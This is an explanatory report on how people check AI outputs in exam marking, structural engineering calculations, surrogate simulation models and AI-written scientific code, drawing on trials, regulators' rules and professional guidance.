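Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, report a randomised trial of AI-drafted feedback, run in early 2025 with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. Their system, FeedbackWriter, uses the language model GPT-4o. A detailed rubric lists what each essay should contain, for instance that almond milk and oat milk are substitutes in consumption. For each item, the system highlights relevant sentences,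 assesses whether the student has met the requirement and drafts a comment. The teaching assistant can reverse the assessment, and students receive only the comments that the teaching assistant inserts.

The researchers randomly assigned the assistants, along with their class sections, to this system or to a similar interface without AI suggestions. The two groups swapped for the second essay. Scores rose by an average of 23 percentage points between first and final drafts with the AI, compared with 17 without it. After adjustment for first-draft quality and other differences, the AI's advantage was about 5 points. Results on a later test of the same economics did not differ significantly. The assistants wrote an average of 286 words of feedback with the AI and 157 without it, but grading took about as long.

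GPT-4o scored the drafts, using the same procedure that FeedbackWriter used to judge rubric items. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect what GPT-4o scores as a good answer. Lu and colleagues reply that the AI's comments did not contain the expected solutions and could influence revisions only indirectly. They also asked an expert to judge 2,100 rubric items in 60 essays, and GPT-4o matched the expert on 84.6% of the items.

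The assistants' scores agreed more closely when they used the AI. They may have applied the rubric better, but their scores would also agree more closely if they all leaned towards the AI's judgements, even where those judgements were wrong.

### What an acceptance rate shows

The assistants accepted 21,523 of the AI's rubric judgements and changed 2,747, an acceptance rate of 88.7%. University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* presents the corrections as evidence that human oversight matters. The corrections show that the assistants were not approving everything automatically, but not what share of the AI's errors they caught. A high acceptance rate could result from accurate marking by the AI or from reviewers approving its judgements without reading the essays.

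The share of judgements that reviewers change depends on how often the AI is wrong and on both of the reviewers' own rates:

Share changed = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate

The expert's judgements suggest an error rate of about 15.4%. If the assistants never changed a correct judgement, their catch rate was 0.113 / 0.154, or about 73%. If they wrongly changed 5% of the correct judgements, it was about 46%. Changing 11.3% of judgements at random would have produced the same acceptance rate, with a catch rate of 11.3%. These figures are rough because they rely on one expert's reading of 60 essays. To measure the catch rate properly, an expert would have to re-mark a random sample of accepted and changed judgements without knowing which were which.

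The number of corrections also fell during the trial, from more than four per essay on the first assignment to fewer than one on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer rubrics making the AI more accurate. That is plausible, but the groups had swapped, so different assistants were using the AI on the second assignment, and they may have checked less thoroughly.

In interviews, the assistants said they formed their own view before consulting the AI's. They found it easy to correct the AI when it was too strict, which was its usual fault, but harder to notice when it wrongly passed an item. One explained, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something." Lu and colleagues therefore suggest that if the AI has to err, it should err on the strict side. This is sensible for feedback on a draft, where an unfair criticism does the student little harm. In an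 exam, a student would lose marks each time a reviewer missed an unfair criticism.

### A person and an AI mark blind

In this form of AI-assisted marking, an examiner marks the script without seeing the AI's mark, and the AI marks it separately. Williamson notes that this prevents the AI's mark from anchoring the examiner's. If the marks differ by more than a set tolerance, a third person reads the script and decides. That person needs to know the likely faults of both human and AI marks, and to be confident enough to weigh one against the other.

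Errors get through if they are smaller than the tolerance or if the examiner and the AI both make them, for example by rewarding polished prose with little argument behind it. The tolerance also affects which students get a third reading. The AI markers in the three-university psychology study took an average of 11.9 marks off first-class work, so a tolerance of 10 marks would send many of the best essays to a third reader. Williamson recommends monitoring whether some groups of students are over-represented among the disputed scripts.

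Suppose 1,000 essays take ten minutes each to mark, and 15% of them need a third marker, always a person, to settle a disagreement between the first two. One examiner working alone would need about 167 hours. Using AI as the second marker would raise the human marking time to about 192 hours, while using a person would raise it to about 358. AI therefore saves time only where two people already mark every essay. Exam boards in England do not usually mark essays twice because they consider it too slow and expensive.

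The board also has to decide how to calculate the mark when there is no dispute. If the examiner gives 60 and the AI gives 54, averaging them produces 57, and the student loses three marks that no person decided to take away. Using the examiner's mark avoids this and limits the AI to a checking role.

### AI checks human marks

An AI used only to check marks can help find problems with individual examiners. Suppose one examiner's marks average three below the AI's, while her colleagues' marks are close to the AI's. She may be too harsh, or the AI may be too generous to the kind of answers in her batch. A senior examiner can re-mark a sample to find out, then retrain her or correct her marks if necessary.

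Using AI to check marks adds work, but it may help senior examiners choose which scripts to review. In England, a second person currently reads a script only if the exam board selects it for a quality check or investigates an enquiry after results. An AI check could reveal a wrong mark before the student receives it, provided the AI does not make the same mistake. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) describes quality assurance and training new markers as promising uses of AI.

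### People watch only the statistics

Letting the AI mark everything while specialists monitor the results saves the most time. The specialists can track each question's average mark, its spread of marks and how well it separates strong students from weak ones. If the average on one question drops after a software update, they can investigate.

Individual errors can be invisible in these figures. Suppose that among 10,000 students, the AI gives 200 five marks too many and another 200 five too few. The average does not change. If the errors are unrelated to the students' ability, a standard deviation that should have been 10 rises only to about 10.05. Nobody would notice such a small change, although 400 students have the wrong mark.

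Williamson leaves open whether watching statistics counts as human review. She also cites Casabianca and colleagues' warning that the research needed to justify an AI's marks is slow and costly, which reduces the saving from using AI.

### Ofqual's rule and the industry's reply

In September 2023, Ofqual told all awarding organisations, the bodies that set and award qualifications in England, that using AI as the sole marker breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explained that its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make the results unfair. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* cites Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person who marks work or reviews marking. Gateway, an awarding organisation, applies the ban to all its qualifications, including those that schools and colleges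 mark themselves.

Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026, with new aims that include supporting safe AI-driven innovation and growth. In its notice, carried in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, Ofqual states that "our regulatory approach remains the same", so the update appears to leave the ban in place.

The ban clearly rules out letting the AI mark everything while people watch the statistics, but it is less clear how much a person must do before the AI stops being the sole marker. A teacher who approves every mark without reading the scripts has taken part in the process but has not judged the work. Williamson says that using AI even as the primary marker would not comply, but she does not say how much human involvement is enough.

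The e-Assessment Association, a professional body for the assessment industry, objects to comparing AI with an idealised human examiner. Its paper *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that people get tired and their standards drift. Exam boards already use double marking, moderation and statistical monitoring because no single judgement is perfectly consistent. The association wants regulators to ask whether AI can make marking fairer and more accurate within such a system. It cites a project that marked tens of thousands of answers, in which AI agreed with moderated marks more than 91% of the time and people reviewed the answers where confidence was low. The association does not correct that figure for chance agreement or say whether it includes the answers that people reviewed.

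The industry is right that human marking needs checks and that an AI marker should be compared realistically with human markers. But the existing checks suit a system with many examiners, where one harsh examiner affects only the scripts they mark. An AI marker with the same fault could affect every student who sat the exam. Williamson also cites Paul Newton's observation that the public tolerates random error in marking more readily than bias, because bias looks like partiality. An AI that makes fewer errors than people could still lose public trust if its errors fall mainly on one group.

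### Appeals when no person gave the first mark

Speaking to MPs about appeals in January 2026, Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, said that students should be able to ask why they received a mark and to have a different human being look at their work (House of Commons Education Committee, *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation*, 2026). If an AI produced the first mark, no examiner can give reasons, and any explanation the AI generates may not match how it arrived at the mark.

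An appeal would have to begin with a trained person marking the script from scratch, because running the AI again might repeat the error or produce a different mark for no clear reason. The board would also need a rule that the person's mark prevails. Otherwise, students could be left with two conflicting marks and nobody responsible for choosing between them.

A successful appeal also raises doubts about other students' marks. Suppose a simple rule-based program rejected the chemical symbol for oxygen when the mark scheme allowed it. The board could find every script with that answer and correct the marks. With an opaque model, the board may not know why the error happened, and so may not know which other scripts to check. Williamson asks whether the board would then have to re-mark everything by hand. Re-marking only some scripts would also be a problem, because people and the AI would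 in practice apply slightly different criteria.

The board cannot rely on appeals to reveal how widespread an error is. Students who received too many marks have no reason to complain, and others may not realise that they received too few. After a successful appeal, examiners should at least re-mark a random sample from the whole exam, along with answers similar to the one the AI marked wrongly.

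### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including those that score exams, as high-risk. According to its preamble, such systems can shape a person's education and career, and therefore their ability to earn a living, and may discriminate if poorly designed.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

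- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its outputs correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse an output;
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system, such as an exam board or university, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to check every mark or sets a minimum catch rate. How much oversight is needed depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, so a board could disagree with a regulator about whether monitoring statistics is enough.

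AI that only checks human marks may not count as high-risk. Article 6 allows an exemption for systems that detect departures from earlier decision patterns, as long as they do not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The preamble gives the example of software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles individuals.

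The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that amendments in force since 27 July have postponed the high-risk duties. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for exam scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

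## Checking AI-assisted calculations and designs in engineering

Examiners who doubt an AI's mark can only compare it with another judgement, but engineers can usually check an AI's structural calculation against the laws of statics. They can often prove it wrong this way without knowing how the model works. However, a calculation that satisfies those laws can still be wrong if it describes a different structure from the one on the drawings.

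### A beam with the wrong supports

Take a beam that spans 8 m and carries a uniform load of 10 kN per metre. Its supports hold both ends up but let them rotate, which engineers call simply supported. The designer needs the maximum bending moment, which largely determines how strong the beam must be. For a load *w* per metre and a span *L*, it occurs at midspan:

*M* = *wL*²/8 = 10 × 8² / 8 = 80 kNm

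Suppose an AI model answers 53.3 kNm and shows its working as 10 × 8² / 12. The arithmetic is right, but *wL*²/12 is the formula for the moment at the ends of a beam with fixed ends, where the supports prevent any rotation. The AI has analysed the wrong type of beam, so its answer is one third too low. A beam sized for that answer would face a moment 50% larger than the designer allowed for. Assuming fixed ends would also lead the designer to predict only a fifth of the correct sag.

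*Modelling process*, from the guidance site engineers.scot, separates the stages at which such an error can enter. An engineering model sets out the features of the structure that matter, and an analysis model turns them into mathematics and data for the software. The computer then produces a raw solution, which an engineer assesses before accepting any of it. The error in the beam entered between the engineering model and the analysis model. Rechecking the arithmetic would miss it, because that covers only the step from the analysis model to the solution.

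### The sequence of checks

| Check | Applied to the beam | Does it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and assumptions | Compare the span, load and supports with the drawings | Yes, if the checker looks at the supports as well as the numbers |
| Source of the formula | Find *wL*²/12 in a handbook | Only if the checker reads which supports it applies to |
| Units | kN/m × m² = kNm | No |
| Equilibrium | Balance the moments on half the beam | Yes |
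| Limiting cases | Reduce the span to zero, so that the moment should vanish | No, because *wL*²/12 vanishes too |
| Rough hand calculation | 80 kN at midspan would give 160 kNm, and spreading it evenly halves that | Yes |
| Independent model | Build the beam in other software from the drawings | Yes, unless the checker copies the supports from the AI's version |

For the equilibrium check, each support carries half the total load, or 40 kN. On the left half of the beam, the support pushes up with 40 kN at 4 m from midspan, which contributes 160 kNm. The load on that half is also 40 kN and acts on average 2 m from midspan, which subtracts 80 kNm. The beam has to resist the remaining 80 kNm. Adding up the vertical forces would not have been enough, because each support carries 40 kN in both versions of the beam.

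The equilibrium check catches the error only because the AI gave a single number. Suppose it had given moments for a beam with fixed ends, 53.3 kNm at each end and 26.7 kNm in the middle. The moment at one end and the moment in the middle add up to 80 kNm, which satisfies equilibrium. Only the drawings show that the real ends can rotate, so the checker should start with the assumptions.

A limiting case is more useful if it distinguishes between the assumptions that might be in doubt. Here the checker could ask what happens to the end moments as the supports' resistance to rotation approaches zero. The moments should also fall to zero, and a model that still gives 53.3 kNm has the wrong supports.

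Real connections often fall between the two extremes. If nobody can determine how much the ends will rotate, the engineer can calculate both cases and design the middle of the beam for 80 kNm and the connections for 53.3 kNm.

A rough calculation accurate to within 20% will expose an error of one third but not one of 5%. *Control strategies for structural design*, from engineers.scot, recommends hand calculators for preliminary work and quick checks but not for final calculations, because people mistype values. It also advises checking the data that goes into the software and whether the structure falls within the scope of the design code. A formula taken from the code may not apply to an innovative building. The site's example is Ronan Point, a London tower block that partly collapsed in 1968.

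### The Institution of Structural Engineers' guidance

Producing calculations used to take most of a structural engineer's design time. The Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE), a UK-based professional body, thinks this slowness was useful because it gave designers time to reconsider the basis of their model. Computers reduced that time, so IStructE considers more formal checks necessary. A language model that also writes the calculations reduces it further.

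In July 2026 the institution announced *Calculation models* (2026), a guide to quality control for software-based calculations. It tells engineers to work out a conceptual model before they open the software, verify the result independently and watch for default settings they did not choose. A default support condition could easily cause the error in the beam.

The guide comes with a certificate on which the checking engineer records how deep the check went:

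- a process check confirms that the designer did all the required calculations and that the design complies with the codes;
- spot checks look at key elements whose failure could endanger life;
- a basic check looks for failures that could cause collapse or significant damage;
- a full check covers every element in detail.

A process check could easily pass the beam, since there is a bending moment calculation and it cites a real formula. Spot checks would find the error only if the checker chose this beam. Recording the depth of the check matters because a signature alone would suggest the same assurance in every case.

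A companion to IStructE's *Calculation models* covers language models and advises engineers to treat one like an inexperienced junior engineer, but one who is overconfident and unlikely to ask for help. It recommends asking for one step at a time, such as the shear capacity of a column, with clause numbers and definitions for every quantity. It also advises engineers to work through the numbers themselves and to keep the design code to hand, because language models invent equations and clauses. The advice about arithmetic rests partly on an answer that GPT-4 gave in June 2025, so it may soon be out of date.

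IStructE strongly discourages using language models to approve designs without human review. A designer may use one to look for omissions in their own work, but a competent chartered or licensed engineer must then check the work and accept responsibility for its correctness.

The rules are stricter for structures that need an independent check. The Design Manual for Roads and Bridges, the UK's main technical standard for motorways and trunk roads, has checking categories from 0 to 3. A separate team checks a Category 2 design, and a separate organisation checks a Category 3 design. IStructE says the designer must record which language model they used and tell the checker, who should not use the same model or any tool built on the same underlying model.

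AI tools with different brand names may run on the same model. Many engineering firms' own tools are "wrappers", which pass requests to a commercial model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Suppose a designer and a checker at different firms each ask their firm's tool about "an 8 m beam between two walls". If both tools use the same model, both may assume fixed ends and return a bending moment of 53.3 kNm, and the checker could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

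Using different models reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The three AI markers that Corsi and colleagues tested came from different companies, but they still erred in the same direction far more often than they would have by chance. The rule also doesn't address assumptions that the designer passes on with the calculation. A checker who wants an independent answer has to go back to the drawings and the site information.

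### When a neural network replaces the simulation

Engineers can check a beam formula line by line, but many structures need a finite element simulation, which divides a part into thousands of small pieces and solves the equations for all of them together. This can take hours, so some engineers train a neural network on past simulation results to serve as a surrogate model, a stand-in that gives near-instant predictions. Large neural networks are usually opaque, so engineers have to check their predictions against results from other sources.

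As with any simulation, engineers have to verify that the software solves its equations correctly and validate those equations against the real object. A surrogate adds another place for errors, because it may differ from the simulation, which may itself differ from reality. For any one design:

|surrogate − reality| ≤ |surrogate − simulation| + |simulation − reality|

Suppose a surrogate model predicts a stress of 190 N/mm² in a bracket, the simulation gives 200 and a load test measures 220. A developer who compares the surrogate only with the simulation will report an error of 5%, but the prediction is almost 14% below the measured stress, which is an error on the unsafe side. Some tests therefore have to be physical.

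**Test data.** The test cases must differ from the training data in the same way that future designs will. If a developer simulates every bracket under 50 loads and sets aside a random tenth of the results for testing, nearly every bracket in the test will also appear in the training data. The test will then measure the surrogate's accuracy only for new loads on brackets it was trained on. To measure its accuracy on new brackets, the developer has to hold back all 50 results for some brackets.

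**Range of application.** Setting limits on each input separately does not define a surrogate model's range well enough. If the training data contains short thin brackets and long thick ones, a long thin bracket is within both limits but unlike anything in the data. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten inputs with five values each give almost 10 million combinations. The conditions under which a machine-learned component is meant to work are called its operational design domain (ODD). *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage* (2026) proposes measures of how well data covers an ODD with many inputs, and demonstrates them on simulations of mid-air collision avoidance.

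Some surrogates give a range with each prediction, and engineers can test whether these ranges are accurate. If a surrogate gives 95% ranges for 200 brackets held back from training, about 190 of the true results should fall inside them. If only 170 do, the ranges are too narrow. Even a good result is little evidence that the ranges will be accurate for designs unlike those tested.

A neural network will return a number for almost any input, and the number doesn't show whether the input was unlike the training data. The software around the network should therefore check each design first, and send it to the full simulation if it is too different from that data. It should also use the simulation when the uncertainty in a prediction could change the decision. With a stress limit of 250 N/mm², a prediction of 200 ± 15 can stand, but 240 ± 15 needs the simulation because the stress could be over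 the limit. Engineers should test the range check by submitting designs that they know to be out of range and counting how many still get a prediction from the network.

*Case for a unified surrogate modelling framework in the age of AI* (Semenova, 2025) argues that surrogate modelling lacks common standards for nearly every step, including sampling the data and measuring the errors. Two suppliers who both claim an error of 2% may therefore have measured it in different ways.

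Engineers can limit the risk by using the surrogate for only a small part of the calculation. *MODEL-SI final dissemination event*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), presents a project in which a surrogate supplies only the aerodynamic forces, with a measure of their uncertainty. Conventional software still calculates how the aircraft flies and how its structure responds. An earlier workshop described the machine learning as limited to "simple regression problems". Engineers can compare predicted forces with wind tunnel measurements far more easily than they could check a network that predicted an aircraft's safety directly from its shape.

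### The current ASME and EASA texts

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has well-established texts for physics-based simulation. Its *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2020, reaffirmed 2025) provides a common language and general guidance on building confidence in structural models. The current terminology standard dates from 2022, and a new edition is due in 2027. ASME's *Guide to a Model Life Cycle Approach* (2026) covers a model from its first requirements to its retirement. It includes maintenance, which matters for a surrogate model that its owner keeps retraining.

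Methods for checking machine learning models are less settled. An ASME subcommittee is working on them, and its chair is Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. His paper *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* proposes a way to assess models that predict physical values. It sets out axioms that must hold for such a model to be credible, and assessors judge whether each one can reasonably be shown to be true. Kaizer chose this approach because a checklist based on past experience may miss errors that nobody has met before. He also treats physics-based models as a special case of data-driven ones, in which engineers know more than the data alone can show. An engineer who switches to an opaque surrogate loses that extra knowledge and needs more test data to make up for it.

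EASA was also still developing its AI texts in September 2026, when it summarised them for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that a second proposal will link them to existing aviation rules. EASA's guidance for developers is in a concept paper, last issued in March 2024. A proposed third issue, published in June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, adds further AI techniques, as well as systems that may operate with no person present.

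EASA expects evidence that an AI system performs safely within its declared domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that developers have had no further guidance on how to define that domain, and offers a method for doing so.

EASA suggests that AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. Organisations that rely on the outputs without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This seems right, provided that full verification includes checking the AI's assumptions, such as the support conditions in a structural calculation.

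Guidance on conventional aircraft structures already relies largely on external evidence. According to the extracts in IFASD's *Additional information and links*, which accompany a talk by EASA, assessors should consider how accurate or conservative an analysis is, and compare the structure with ones that engineers have already tested. Both are possible in principle with an opaque surrogate model. Under the same guidance, engineers should also identify why test results differ from the analysis, which would be harder with such a model. Engineers using a physics-based model might trace the mismatch to a joint that is less stiff than they assumed, but those using a neural network may never find a reason, and can only narrow the model's permitted range or collect more data.

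### Responsible charge and NSPE Case 24-2

Licensed engineers in the United States seal plans to take professional responsibility for them. They may do so only if they have been in responsible charge, the legal duty to direct and control the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) holds that this means active involvement "from conception to completion". Reviewing finished drawings does not meet this definition if the engineer took no part in developing them. An engineer who only checked an AI's final output therefore could not seal it, even if the check were flawless.

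NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025) describes Case 24-2, in which its Board of Ethical Review considered an engineer's use of AI. The environmental engineer had to write a report on a contaminant and to design changes to groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts had retired. The engineer used AI software to draft the report and an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to produce the plans.

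The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, but only skimmed the plans. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The board found the use of AI for the report partly ethical. The engineer was competent in the subject and had verified the text, but had uploaded the client's information without permission and left out necessary citations. The engineer also failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans before sealing them, though using AI for them was not unethical in itself. The board wants AI-generated technical work to get at least as much scrutiny as human work. It compares using AI to directing an intern, whose recommendations an engineer should challenge and understand before accepting.

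The board is less clear about disclosure. In its discussion, it says that the AI's large contribution warranted disclosure under the ethics code, but in its conclusion it finds no obligation to tell the client unless the contract requires it. In the UK, IStructE's *Implementing AI in structural engineering* says that engineers should always be open with clients about what they use AI for.

The board concluded that the review had been inadequate, partly because of the errors. That is reasonable here because the engineer had only skimmed the plans, but a careful reviewer can also miss an error. An engineer who wants to show that a review was adequate needs a record of what they checked.

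Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering associations, takes a similar view of responsibility in its 2026 advice. In *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, it says that engineers cannot delegate their responsibility to a tool and should approve only work that they understand well enough to justify. It matches the checks to the risk:

| Risk | Example | Controls |
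|---|---|---|
| Low | Improving the wording of a text | Basic review |
| Medium | Supporting a preliminary analysis | Review by a competent engineer, who compares it with known data, calculations or standards |
| High | Influencing a design decision or formal sign-off | Formal verification and validation, traceable sources and assumptions, independent review |

The beam calculation would be high-risk if it determined the size of the beam. But a calculation can change risk category without anyone deciding that it should. An engineer may ask for a rough estimate of the bending moment during preliminary analysis, and the same number may still be in the final design six months later.

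### North Carolina's reproducibility requirement

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors goes further than NSPE in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). Licensees who use AI "shall" be able to reproduce its output without any AI program. They must also oversee all input data, and the board expects them to keep detailed records of inputs, outputs and validation. Licensees should not use AI for work in which they lack established competence.

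The requirement is that an engineer can reproduce the output, so they need not do it every time. This is easy for the beam, and it is also a useful test of competence, since an engineer who could not derive the 80 kNm should not seal the design. IStructE has a related concern about graduates, and suggests withholding AI design tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown that they understand the process.

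The requirement's meaning is much less clear when a computer found the design by searching through thousands of candidates. A recent study of a floating wind turbine shows what such a search involves.

### A closed-loop design study

*Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026, preprint) describes The AI Engineer, a system used to design the floating foundation of a 20 MW offshore wind turbine. A language model runs the process, but conventional engineering software does the physics calculations and returns the same results every time it is given the same inputs.

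The language model first turns written requirements into a structured specification. A structural solver and an optimiser then find an efficient layout by removing material where it does little and adding it where needed. The system scales this layout up to the turbine's size. Another optimiser adjusts the parts' dimensions while a simulation tests each version under wind and waves. Finally, the system produces drawings and a report.

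After each phase, the system compares the results with limits from the design rules. One such limit is on the unity check, the load effect on a part divided by its capacity. A value of 1.05 means the part is overloaded by 5%, and the system has to change the design and run the phase again. The language model cannot override this result, which is the main advantage over a model that checks its own written reasoning.

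Candidates that meet the limits also get a score out of 100. With each component scored from 0 to 100, the formula is:

*S* = 0.15 × capacity + 0.30 × steel use + 0.25 × cost + 0.15 × ease of construction + 0.15 × fatigue life

The search stops only when a candidate scores at least 85, with no component below 60. The researchers submitted their best candidate, which scored 91, to the China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures. After three rounds of questions and some refinements to the design, the society granted Approval in Principle, which means the concept meets the relevant rules and can go on to detailed design.

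Yu and colleagues compared the design with TuQiang, a 20 MW foundation that more than 200 people had developed over two years. The new design needed 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt instead of 278, a saving of 450 tonnes over the whole turbine. Its estimated cost per kilowatt was 8.1% lower. These savings are calculated, because nobody has built the new foundation.

The approval is impressive evidence for this one design, but it cannot show that the scoring threshold predicts what a certifier will accept, though Yu and colleagues treat it as proof. They submitted no designs that scored below 85, so nobody knows whether the society would have approved those too. If every approval rate seemed equally likely beforehand, one success gives the next design only a two-thirds chance of approval.

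They also compared the scores for 11 existing projects with a second set based on published classification rules. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.717. But the researchers produced the second set themselves, so this correlation does not show how closely the scores match the judgement of actual certifiers.

The score mostly reflects economics. A design that scored 60 for fatigue life and 90 for everything else would get 85.5 overall and pass. The structure is protected by physical limits that each candidate must meet separately, and checking them depends on the software's inputs. If the language model specified fixed ends for the 8 m beam, a solver would return an end moment of 53.3 kNm every time, without warning. The society's questions about the design basis and load paths were therefore an important part of the checking.

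Yu and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their simulation does not resolve effects such as breaking waves hitting the structure, which would need tank tests or simulations that take far more computing. People still have to do the detailed design. The language model's choices can vary between runs, so they recommend repeating the search several times with fixed software versions. They want the engineer who submits the design to remain accountable for it.

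### Can anyone reproduce a design found by search?

No engineer could reproduce a design that came from a large search if that meant finding it again without AI. Suppose a structure has 12 groups of members, each available in ten sizes. That gives 10¹² combinations, and analysing them all at one second each would take more than 31,000 years. An optimiser examines only a tiny fraction of them, but a person working by hand would have little chance of arriving at the same design.

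Rerunning the search is feasible if the developers keep good records. Yu and colleagues' system stores its logs, solver inputs and digital fingerprints of its files, so an auditor can reconstruct the calculations behind the design. This helped the researchers answer the certifier's questions. But a rerun repeats any wrong assumption, and it doesn't meet North Carolina's requirement that the check be independent of the AI program.

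A third possibility is to reproduce the evidence that the chosen design is safe. An engineer takes the final geometry, works out the loads from the site data, and calculates the stresses, stability and fatigue life in other software. This requires one careful analysis, no matter how many candidate designs the search considered. It seems the most sensible reading of North Carolina's requirement, though the guidelines are not explicit. The analysis would not show that the design is the lightest or cheapest available, but public safety does not depend on that.

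The independent analysis is especially important after a large search, because the search tends to select designs whose performance its own software overestimates. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally strong, and the software's estimates of their strength have random errors with a standard deviation of 5%. The design that looks best will appear about 16% stronger than it is, on average. Errors in real simulations are not random in this way, but an optimiser can still move towards shapes whose performance the simulation overestimates. Running the selected design through the same software again would repeat the overestimate.

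Reproducing the safety evidence is not enough to put an engineer in responsible charge as NSPE defines it, because that also requires involvement in the design process. For a search, this means deciding on the loads, supports, limits and objectives before it starts. Yu and colleagues' system also lets engineers inspect the results between phases and change the constraints. During those pauses, an engineer can compare the supports in the analysis model with the drawings and correct any errors before the search optimises thousands of candidates for the wrong structure.

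## Reviewing code and simulations written by AI

A reviewer can run AI-written code as well as read it, so they can check it in more ways than a written calculation. They can test the code on chosen inputs, compare its results with those of an older program, and check properties that the results must have. Each kind of check misses some errors that another would catch.

| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
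|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | A wrong formula, a forgotten case, a password left in the file | Effects that build up over thousands of steps, or that arise between distant parts of a program |
| Running tests | A wrong result in any case that the tests cover | Anything outside those cases, and anything the tests themselves get wrong |
| Comparing with an older program | Any difference on the inputs tried, even if nobody knows the right answer | Errors that both programs share |
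| Checking a property | Any result that breaks the rule, such as a sorted list with an item missing | Wrong results that obey the rule, such as a complete list in the wrong order |

How much checking a program needs depends partly on whether its errors are visible in use. Engelhardt contrasts personal productivity apps with physics simulations. Someone who asks an AI for a to-do list app will soon notice if tasks disappear, but using a simulation does not reveal that its results are wrong, so the user has to know which checks to ask for.

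### An oscillator that gains energy

Suppose an AI writes a simulation of a weight bouncing on a spring without friction. The weight has position *x*, measured from its resting point, and velocity *v*. Its angular frequency *ω* is 2π divided by the time that one full swing takes. The program uses the forward Euler method, the simplest way of moving a simulation through time. For each short step Δ*t*, it assumes that the velocity and the acceleration stay constant:

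new *x* = *x* + *v*Δ*t*

new *v* = *v* − *ω*²*x*Δ*t*

The energy of the weight and spring, per unit of mass, is *E* = ½(*v*² + *ω*²*x*²). Without friction it should never change. Putting the new position and velocity into this formula gives:

new *E* = ½[(*v* − *ω*²*x*Δ*t*)² + *ω*²(*x* + *v*Δ*t*)²] = *E* × [1 + (*ω*Δ*t*)²]

Every step therefore adds energy that the real system would not have. If *ω*Δ*t* is 0.01, the energy grows by only 0.01% per step. After 10,000 steps, or about 16 swings, it is 1.0001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times its true value, and the swings are 65% too wide.

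The plot is a smooth wave throughout, and the time per swing is almost exactly right. The first swing ends only about 3% too wide, so a reviewer who plots one or two swings will see nothing wrong. Plotting all 16 shows the wave growing, but the reviewer may take this for the system's real behaviour.

Reading the code doesn't help much unless the reader knows how forward Euler treats oscillators, because the program follows the method correctly. A test that allows a 5% difference between the computed position after one swing and the exact answer will pass. Comparing the results with those of an older program would reveal the discrepancy if the older program used a different method. The quickest check is to print the energy at the beginning and end of the simulation. The two values should be equal.

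Using the new velocity instead of the old one to update the position fixes the program. The energy of a weight released from rest then stays within about half a percent of its starting value. The fix changes only one variable in one line, a difference that is easy to overlook in a long file.

A reviewer who doesn't know which quantities should stay constant can halve the time step and simulate the same 16 swings again. This lowers the final energy from 2.7 times the true value to about 1.65 times. A result that changes this much with the time step is not yet reliable. Forward Euler would need about a million steps to keep the energy error below 1% over those swings.

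The energy check can also miss a wrong input. If the AI had used a better method but the wrong spring stiffness, the program would conserve the energy of the wrong spring and pass. The beam with the wrong supports could satisfy equilibrium for the same reason. To catch a wrong stiffness, the reviewer has to compare the input with the real spring's stiffness or time the real spring's oscillation.

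Engelhardt's list of checks for simulations also includes cases with a known exact answer and a second solution by a different method. He accepts that these checks make hidden errors less likely but don't rule them out. Asking the same AI to write the simulation again is a weak check, because both versions share the model's systematic errors. The AI often runs the checks too, and Engelhardt insists that it should never be the only judge of whether its work passes. For the spring, a reviewer can export the positions and velocities and calculate the energy in a spreadsheet.

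### How researchers and programmers say they check

Few researchers report checks that would expose the faulty spring simulation. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) draws on 506 usable accounts from a 2025 survey of researchers who write code, nearly all in the United States. Each person described one recent task and how they had decided whether the AI's output was acceptable. In the accounts, 52.8% ran the code, 19.4% read it and 16.2% looked at a plot, and some did more than one of these. Only 7.5% compared the output with a known result, 2.8% used automated tests, and 2.0% asked a colleague or another knowledgeable person to check.

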